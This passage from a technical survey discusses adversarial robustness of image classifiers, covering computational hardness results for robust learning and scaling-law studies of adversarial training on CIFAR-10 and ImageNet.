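Ordinary training produces the fragile classifier here because that classifier is more accurate on clean inputs. Kumano proves that, even with unlimited data, ordinary training misses the robust optimum by a fixed amount whenever the mean has components along directions with at least two different variances. If there are r different variances among these directions, a transformer with r layers is deep enough to represent the optimum. Minimising the adversarial loss then brings the adversarial risk to within order 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible value, where T is the number of training tasks and N is the number of labelled examples per task.

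This shows that no general flaw keeps adversarial training from the robust optimum, but the setting removes the difficulties that adversarial training faces on photographs. For a given set of labelled examples, the transformer's output is a linear function of the new input, so the worst perturbation has an exact formula and training needs no approximate attack. Minimising the surrogate loss also leads to the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk. The main theorem assumes parameters that minimise the adversarial loss and doesn't show that gradient descent can find them. Kumano's proof that gradient flow finds them covers only a two-layer transformer with at most two different variances, when training changes a single matrix.

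In simulations with 100 dimensions and ten different variances, a ten-layer transformer came very close to the optimum with adversarial training but remained far from it with ordinary training. Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard attention to distinguish pairs of image classes that they had not encountered in training. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, it raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4%. With two equally common classes, a model that always gave the same answer would have a robust accuracy of 50%.

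## Computational hardness of finding a robust classifier

Adversarial training may miss a robust classifier because it is a poor method, in which case a better method could close the gap. It is also possible that no algorithm can find such a classifier in a reasonable time. An algorithm is usually called efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's dimension. A problem is computationally hard if no efficient algorithm solves it.

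Computational hardness is a separate problem from a shortage of data. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) shows that if a robust classifier is on a known list of candidates, the number of training examples needed to find a good one grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. A list of 2^3072 (about 10⁹²⁵) candidates would require on the order of 3,072 examples, but nobody could check that many candidates one by one. The voting methods of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri also need few examples, but they rely on a routine that minimises the robust training error, which may be slow.

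### The statistical query model

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that proving every efficient algorithm fails at a reasonable learning problem requires an unproven assumption at least as strong as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn avoided such assumptions by restricting what the learner can do.

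The hardness result uses the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, the learner never sees individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function that gives every input a value between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over each class, with an error of up to τ. A learner with real data can simulate T such queries with roughly T/τ² examples. Gradient descent fits the model because each step depends on an average over the data, whereas a nearest-neighbour rule compares individual examples and so does not fit.

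### A task with hidden directions

In this task, the two classes differ only along a few hidden directions in d-dimensional space. In a small version of the task, the coordinate along each hidden direction is +1 or −1 with equal probability for class A. For class B, it is 0 with probability 2/3, and +√3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Along all other directions, both classes are standard Gaussian noise.

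Both kinds of hidden coordinate have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, like a standard normal variable, so means, variances and correlations don't reveal the classes or the hidden directions. Fourth powers do, because they average 1 in class A and 3 in class B. But if the coordinate instead takes ten possible values in one class and eleven in the other, the averages of all powers up to the 19th match those of a normal variable. The full construction matches even more of these averages and adds a little noise to each value.

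Someone who knows the hidden directions can classify robustly by checking whether each hidden coordinate is closer to a class A value or a class B value and going with the majority. If the small version has 100 hidden directions, an attacker must move at least 50 coordinates by at least 0.37 each to change the result, which takes an ℓ2 distance of at least 2.6.

A learner that does not know the directions has to search for them among exponentially many candidate sets. These sets are almost perpendicular to one another, and any one query can detect only a tiny fraction of them. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn prove that the learner needs at least 2^(d^c) queries for some constant c > 0, even if the answers are almost exact. Yet on the order of d examples contain enough information to identify a robust classifier.

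The task described so far is hard even without an attacker. Adding one more coordinate, which is 0 in one class and a small number ρ in the other, makes ordinary learning easy because a linear classifier can use it to separate the classes. An attacker with a budget above ρ can give this coordinate the same value in both classes, which leaves the learner with the original hard task.

This is a barrier for gradient descent and similar methods, but not necessarily for every efficient algorithm. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn believed no efficient algorithm could solve their task. Some problems that are exponentially hard for statistical queries have efficient algorithms, but the only such problems they knew of in 2018 involved linear equations over finite fields.

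### Hardness from cryptography

Under cryptographic assumptions, the barrier extends to every efficient algorithm. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) builds a classification task from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. One class consists of random strings and the other of the generator's outputs, and an extra bit in each example gives its label. The generator calculates with the product of two large primes, and it has a trapdoor that lets anyone who knows the primes recognise its outputs.

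Earlier work claimed that the trapdoor gives an efficient classifier that withstands very large perturbations. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan object in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) that the trapdoor test works only on intact outputs, so the classifier would have to undo the attacker's changes by trial and error. In a string of 1,000 bits, there are about 500,000 ways to flip 2 bits, but about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to flip 20.

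Degwekar and colleagues solve this problem with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a decoder can recover it after limited damage. They construct each example as follows:

1. Draw a random string x and use a secret key to compute a single bit F(x). Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict this bit for a new x.
2. Keep the bit for class 0 and flip it for class 1.
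3. Encode x and the bit together with the error-correcting code.
4. Put the label in front as an extra bit.

An ordinary classifier reads the first bit. A robust classifier that has the key ignores that bit, decodes the rest and compares the recovered bit with F(x). If the attacker sets the first bit to 0 in every example, a learner without the key can only guess. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This is a minimal assumption in cryptography.

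In another of their tasks, one class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Solving linear equations separates the classes, but when some bits are flipped at random, separating them becomes learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe is hard. A learner can easily work out how to generate new clean examples of both classes. Generated images greatly improved robustness on CIFAR-10, but even a perfect generator would not help in this task.

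The tasks differ in how large a perturbation an efficient classifier can withstand once it has the secret information.

| Task | Basis for hardness | Perturbation that a known efficient classifier withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions | Proof for statistical queries only | Slightly less than order √(log d), for inputs of length about √d |
| Generator with a trapdoor | Difficulty of recognising squares modulo a product of two primes | A fixed number of flipped bits, however long the input |
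| Secret function with error correction | One-way functions | One eighth of the encoded bits |
| Random linear code | Learning parity with noise | Order √m of m bits |

Degwekar and colleagues also construct tasks that have a robust classifier but no efficient robust classifier. They replace F with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute, and proving that such functions exist requires no cryptographic assumption. The concentration limit covers all classifiers, including those that no computer could run in practice, so for some tasks even the best training may not reach it.

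Computational hardness can also hinder the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) presents a task in which adversarial examples exist but efficient attackers rarely find them. This kind of hardness cannot explain the gap on CIFAR-10, where AutoAttack does find adversarial examples.

### Simple Boolean classes

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler and more general construction, which assumes only that some learning problem on strings of bits is hard without an attacker. The construction repeats each input bit of that problem 2k + 1 times and appends the label. An attacker who may flip k bits can corrupt the appended label but cannot change the majority in any group of copies, so an efficient robust learner for the new problem would also solve the original one.

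*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) uses NP-hardness, instead of a cryptographic assumption, to show that ordinary learning from a limited number of examples can be computationally hard. Gourdeau and colleagues' construction leaves the number of examples unchanged, so the same limits should apply to robust learning.

Another of their theorems concerns monotone conjunctions, rules that give the label 1 if certain bits are all 1. Suppose inputs are strings of 1,000 random bits and the rule depends on 40 of them. Only about one input in 10¹² has the label 1, so even a million training examples will almost certainly all have the label 0. A classifier that always answers 0 has almost no clean error. But more than half of all inputs have at least 20 of the 40 bits set to 1, and an attacker who can flip 20 bits can set the rest to 1, which changes the true label to 1 and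 makes the classifier wrong.

The obstacle is a lack of information, so unlimited computing power would not help. A learner that could request labels for inputs it chose would need only 1,000 of them, starting from a string of ones and switching off one bit at a time. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that for uniformly random inputs, efficient robust learning is possible if the attacker can flip on the order of log n of the n bits, but not if the budget grows faster. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) shows that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the budget, including for broader classes such as linear classifiers. In these results, an answer is correct if it matches the true label of the perturbed input; under the benchmarks' rule, the constant classifier would be almost perfectly robust.

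### If robust image classification were hard

Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a two-class task has a robust classifier, but a single efficient attack makes the classes indistinguishable to every efficient learner. The distributions of attacked examples from the two classes then differ greatly, but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. One can construct one-way functions from any such pair of distributions, as long as examples are easy to generate.

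The construction can work even if efficient learners do better than chance on attacked inputs. Suppose that two classes are equally common, the robust classifier is right on 93% of attacked inputs, and no efficient learner exceeds 74%. The distance between the two attacked distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then at least 2 × 0.93 − 1 = 0.86, while efficient algorithms can detect a difference of at most 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48. The construction works if the square of the first number exceeds the second, and 0.86² is about 0.74, which is above 0.48. A similar gap on CIFAR-10 could therefore be enough, if it came from this kind of hardness.

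Under further conditions, the task would give a weak form of public-key encryption. The sender would encode a secret bit by generating an example of the corresponding class and applying the attack, and the receiver would recover the bit with the robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if natural image classification produced such tools. They suggest that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can probably find it, but nobody has discovered that algorithm yet.

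This argument rests on plausibility. Cryptographers already assume that one-way functions exist, so another could arise from photographs without contradiction. The theorem also requires a single attack that works against every efficient learner, whereas AutoAttack computes new perturbations for each model. Degwekar and colleagues know of no way to construct one-way functions from the hardness of learning a classifier that resists such adaptive attacks.

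### From artificial tasks to photographs

Most of these tasks combine a hard problem with a fragile shortcut to the label. Photographs similarly contain predictive but fragile features. But efficient learners can do little better than guess on the artificial tasks once an attacker removes the shortcut, whereas the best model on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 74%, compared with 10% for guessing. Classifying photographs robustly is clearly not that hard, although computational hardness could still account for some of the remaining 19 points.

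The theorems also describe how difficulty grows with dimension, which reveals little about any particular dimension. The bound for the hidden-directions task is 2^(d^c) queries, with c unspecified. For 3,072 dimensions, it is about 5 × 10¹⁶ if c is 0.5 but only about 5 if c is 0.1. The theorems also apply to families of tasks, and show that no fast algorithm succeeds on every member of a family. For a single fixed distribution, there is always a fast program that outputs the best available classifier, because one could write that classifier into the program. To claim that CIFAR-10 is hard, one would have to specify which family of tasks it belongs to.

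*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a cryptographic lower bound on learning is only as strong as its assumption and the distribution that the scheme generates. None of the schemes above generates data resembling photographs. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis and note that researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

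People classify attacked CIFAR-10 images with an estimated accuracy of about 90%, which is some evidence that an efficient robust classifier exists. It doesn't show that an algorithm could learn one efficiently from 50,000 images, because people have seen far more images than that.

Poor methods probably explain much of the past shortfall. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since 2018, to about 74%, and much of that gain came without additional photographs. Any computational barrier must therefore lie above that level. Further gains require increasing amounts of compute, but this does not show where the barrier lies, because extrapolating from one training recipe does not establish the minimum compute that others would need.

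### Evidence that could decide the question

An efficient method that came close to the concentration limit on CIFAR-10 would rule out computational hardness as an explanation for the gap on that dataset. Failed experiments can't prove hardness, because an untried method may do better. The strongest evidence for hardness would be a proof that robust learning is hard for a family of realistic image distributions. Image generators could supply such a family, since each defines an exact distribution.

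Experiments could at least isolate the difficulty of finding a robust classifier. Researchers could generate images, keep only those that an existing robust network classifies correctly under attack, and train new networks of the same architecture on them from random starting weights. A classifier that withstands these attacks would then exist, the new networks could represent it, and the supply of images would be unlimited. If the new networks still fell far short, the cause would be the training method or the hardness of the search. Repeating the experiment with larger images would show how computing time grows. Exponential growth under many different methods would suggest that the search is hard, while slow growth under any one of them would be evidence against this.

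## Experiments that scale data, model size and compute together

Experiments that change one factor at a time cannot show how much of the gap each factor causes, because the benefit of one factor often depends on the others. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet against 20-step projected gradient descent at 4/255.

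| | 1.3 million images | 13 million more images and longer training |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 54.7% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H (larger) | 54.9% | 60.5% |

The larger network alone adds 0.2 points, and more images with longer training add 3.6. Making both changes adds 5.8 points, 2.0 more than the sum of the separate gains. The comparison is not exact, because the larger network's runs also used a different number of attack steps and, on the larger collection, smaller images.

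A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. It can estimate how much loss would remain if either one grew without limit.

### The scaling law for CIFAR-10

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, fits such a law to CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The researchers used the TRADES loss and a ten-step attack to train eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. Each network saw almost every image only once. They then measured the TRADES loss on the CIFAR-10 test images under a 40-step attack.

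The images came from seven versions of three generators. To compare their quality, the researchers used the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). A standard image classifier, the Inception network, turns each real or generated image into a list of features. If m and C are the mean and covariance matrix of these features, with subscripts for real and generated images, then

FID = ‖m_real − m_gen‖² + tr( C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real C_gen)^(1/2) ),

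where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. A lower FID indicates more realistic images, and the seven versions ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. An FID of zero requires only that the means and covariances match, so it does not guarantee that the two distributions are the same.

The main law predicts the loss from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D and the FID:

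L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′, with B′ = B·(1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E·(1 + FID)^ε.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images of the given quality. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. (This ε is an exponent, not the perturbation budget.) Better images lower E′ but, because ζ is negative, raise the second term.

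Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the law's first five constants to the best generator and the two quality exponents to three others. The law then accurately predicted losses for two held-out generators.

### The best use of a compute budget

Researchers measure training compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. In these experiments, training took about 7,822·N·D FLOPs. Each training step uses about nine times as much compute as a step of ordinary training, because the attack requires 27 passes through the network instead of 3.

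For a fixed budget, the law gives the network size and number of images that minimise the loss:

N ∝ FLOPs^0.48 and D ∝ FLOPs^0.52.

With ten times the compute, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and the dataset 3.3 times as large. With the worst images, a simpler fit to the best loss at each level of compute gave exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for dataset size, so most of the extra compute should go into a larger network.

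According to the scaling law, the previous record holder, a network with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with only 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point higher than the larger network. Some of the earlier shortfall therefore came from dividing compute inefficiently between model size and data. Their largest run, with 366 million parameters, 500 million training images and more than 10²¹ FLOPs, set a record of 73.7% in 2024.

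### Splitting the record model's loss

To apply the law to the record model, take N = 3.66 × 10⁸, D = 5 × 10⁸ and an FID of 1.65, the value for the best generator. The terms are

- size: 6.69 / (3.66 × 10⁸)^0.24 = 0.059
- data: 7.53 / (5 × 10⁸)^0.23 = 0.075
- remainder: 0.48 × 2.65^0.16 = 0.561

for a total loss of 0.695. The remainder makes up 81% of it. The 500 million images included repeats of 300 million distinct ones, and using the smaller number raises the data term only to 0.085. A more complicated formula that Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted gives almost the same split: 0.053, 0.092 and 0.559.

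These shares do not apply to accuracy, because a correct prediction still has a loss unless the network gives the right class 100% probability. At 70%, for example, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. Robust networks are rarely very confident, so much of their loss may come from images they classify correctly.

Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to their models:

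robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L.

For a loss of 0.695, the line gives an accuracy of 73.7%, the same as the AutoAttack result. The two figures should differ by about one point, because the line predicts accuracy under the 40-step attack, which is usually that much higher than under AutoAttack.

The line would reach 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.343, so only the other 0.352 of the record model's loss corresponds to errors. The next table splits those errors into the effect of imperfect images, E′ − E, and the remainder.

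| Source | Loss | Share of loss | Points of robust accuracy | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | 0.059 | 8% | 4.4 | 17% |
| Number of images | 0.075 | 11% | 5.6 | 21% |
| Imperfect images | 0.081 | 12% | 6.1 | 23% |
| Everything else (E) | 0.480 | 69% | 10.2 | 39% |

The points for imperfect images are based on an unlimited number of images. With 500 million perfect images, the data term would rise to 0.099, so robust accuracy would increase by only 4.3 points, to 78.0%.

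The errors in this table add up to 26.3 points, but the gap is 19. Most of the difference is the model's 6.3% clean error, which the law does not separate from failures under attack. The first three rows add up to about 16 points. If robust accuracy rose by that much and clean error stayed at 6.3%, about 3 points of the gap would remain. But larger networks and better data would probably also reduce clean error, which would raise the concentration limit slightly.

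### What each term mixes together

The remainder E is the error that neither larger networks nor more and better images would remove. It includes error from the training method, such as its approximate attack and surrogate loss, and from any weakness common to wide residual networks of every size. It also includes error from ambiguous images and from perturbations that change the visible class. Invalid images alone could account for up to 7 of the 10 points, while concentration can account for only about one point beyond the clean error. The fit cannot separate these causes because all its runs used the same recipe, architecture and benchmark.

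The size and data terms also each combine more than one effect. A larger network can represent more classifiers, but it may also be easier to train. Training used almost every image just once, so more images also meant more training steps. The data term therefore reflects a shortage of both images and training.

Wang, Li and colleagues separated the effect of more data from that of longer training on ImageNet. Adding 13 million images without lengthening the training raised ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points, and then tripling the length of the main training stage added another 2.2 points. If CIFAR-10 behaves similarly, much of its "data" term reflects too few training steps. The images used to estimate that term also came from generators, so it does not measure how much information the original 50,000 photographs lack.

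### The plateau and the estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs

With unlimited perfect images and an infinitely large network, the only remaining loss is E, which is 0.48. On the line, this loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%. With images from the best existing generator, the predicted plateau is 83.7%.

Each tenfold increase in compute removes only about 24% of the loss above the plateau. Beating the record model's robust accuracy by one percentage point would take about 2.5 times as much compute.

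Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs even with unlimited perfect data. Running that computation on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 would take about 3,000 years. Under their scaling law, the best use of this compute is to train a network with about 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion images, which would give a robust accuracy of 88.7%.

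The exponent in 10³⁰ is very uncertain because the curve is almost flat near the 88.7% target. Lowering the target to 88% would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 80. The human estimate of 90.5% is slightly above the plateau, so according to the fitted constants no amount of compute would reach it.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest run used in the fit took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The record model took about six times as much, and its result agrees with the law to within about a point. The estimate of 10³⁰ FLOPs extrapolates the law to 4 billion times the compute of the largest run in the fit.

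An independent result supports the law's size term within the range of existing models. According to the law, increasing a network from 36 to 267 million parameters should add 2.9 points. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues measured a gain of 3.1 points for the same increase, using extra photographs instead of synthetic images.

The predicted height of the plateau depends heavily on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues tried three approaches. The simplest follows the lowest loss observed at each level of compute and extends it as a power law with no floor. The second is the law above, and the third uses a more complicated term for data quality. The following table compares their predictions, using the same line to convert loss to accuracy in each case.

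| Approach | Loss at 10²⁵ FLOPs, existing generator | Robust accuracy at 10²⁵ FLOPs | Plateau with perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 0.50 | 88% | none |
| Main law | 0.61 | 80% | 90% |
| More complicated law | 0.63 | 79% | 87% |

The three approaches agree fairly well on how large a network should be. But at 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute of the record run, the first predicts a robust accuracy above the maximum possible under the second with the same images. The existing runs are too far from any plateau to show which is right. For the best generator, the main law predicts losses from 0.94 for the smallest run to 0.73 for the largest, all well above the estimated floor of 0.56.

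Converting loss to accuracy adds another uncertainty. The line fits the observed models closely (R² = 0.98), but nobody has trained a model with a loss near 0.48. The line must bend at some point, because it gives accuracies above 100% for losses below 0.343. If it bends before the loss falls to 0.48, the plateau is lower than 90%.

The fit also leaves out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that trained on more than 10 million good images, because some did worse than the law predicted. Including them raises the estimate of E only from 0.48 to 0.49. A larger limitation is that all the networks were wide residual networks trained with the same method. A better architecture or method could lower any of the terms, including E, so the plateau applies only to this architecture and training method.

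*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier study by Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about compute with a much cruder formula. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the size, loss, activation function and number of attack steps, and gave some networks a million synthetic images. Among the best networks at each level of compute, robust accuracy grew in proportion to FLOPs^0.01, with an R² of 0.76. At this rate, ten times the compute raises an accuracy of 70% to only 71.6%.

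Extending that trend from the record model to 90% gives about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, close to the later estimate. But the published exponent has only one significant digit, and an exponent of 0.015 would give about 10²⁷ FLOPs. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that once they added synthetic images, the choice of loss and parameter averaging mattered less and model size mattered more.

### Later results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

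No one has yet tested the law's predictions on CIFAR-10 with a larger model. MeanSparse, which Bunzel ranked first in July 2026, has the same architecture as the 2024 record model. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack. Changes in architecture have brought only small gains so far. For example, before the 2024 record, a modified wide residual network had raised the best result from 70.69% to 71.07%.

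In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether large synthetic training sets resemble the benchmark's test images so closely that they inflate robust accuracy. If so, part of the benefit that the scaling law assigns to more and better images would not carry over to new photographs, and the true gap would be larger. But some resemblance is unavoidable, because a good generator should produce images like those in the test set. Testing on photographs collected after the generators were trained would show how much of the gain is real.

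On ImageNet, robustness has improved much faster with scale. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters to match images to their captions. They used about 5 billion samples from DataComp-1B, which contains more than a billion captioned web images. To save compute, they first trained on shrunken images with a two-step attack, then briefly on full-sized images with a three-step attack.

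Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 71.0%, compared with 59.6% for the previous best model, and it used about 12 times the compute. The CIFAR-10 law predicts that 12 times the compute would improve the 2024 CIFAR-10 record by only 2.5 points. Clean accuracy on ImageNet also rose, from 78.9% to 83.9%, and the gap between clean and robust accuracy fell from 19.3 to 12.9 points.

The two datasets are hard to compare. The ImageNet perturbation budget is half as large, earlier ImageNet models had seen far fewer distinct images, and the new images were real. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no sign of saturation, but a curve with a ceiling would also show none while still far below it. Their results do show that limited scale was holding back robustness on ImageNet in 2023.

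These experiments also show why a scaling law for one architecture may not apply to another. When trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, had higher robust accuracy than a vision transformer, 54.2% against 52.5%. With 400 million web images and larger versions of both networks, the transformer led by 62.2% to 58.5%.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a short stack of convolutions and made minor changes to the training method. Together, these small changes had a significant effect on robustness. Part of the remainder in a scaling law for ImageNet would therefore depend on architecture and training.

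Synthetic images now give similar results on ImageNet. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) scaled up both the synthetic data and the networks in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* and reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding images was not enough, because the training loss oscillated and led to overfitting, and they had to change the training strategy to limit this.

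### Indirect evidence from other kinds of attack

Several recent scaling studies measure something other than the worst perturbation within a small budget. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models on geometric masks, image corruptions, style changes and similar alterations. The share of successful attacks fell by 3.2 percentage points on average with ten times the training data, and by 13.4 with ten times the parameters.

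These slopes do not apply to the gap, because the alterations can be large and visible, and nobody optimised them against each model. Larger models in the study also tended to have more training data, with a correlation of 0.59, so the two factors are hard to separate and each slope includes some of the other factor's effect.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training a language model needs before an attack on its text input succeeds only 10% of the time. The compute needed grew roughly as the 0.6 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. A fit to only the smaller models correctly predicted the compute needed for the largest one. But when the researchers trained with a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the 10% target.

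The CIFAR-10 law also leaves out inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies its effect in models that process both images and text. Extra inference compute added little robustness to a model whose image component had received only light adversarial training. The benefit depended strongly on how close the attacked images were to the training data, so experiments would also need to vary inference compute together with the other factors.
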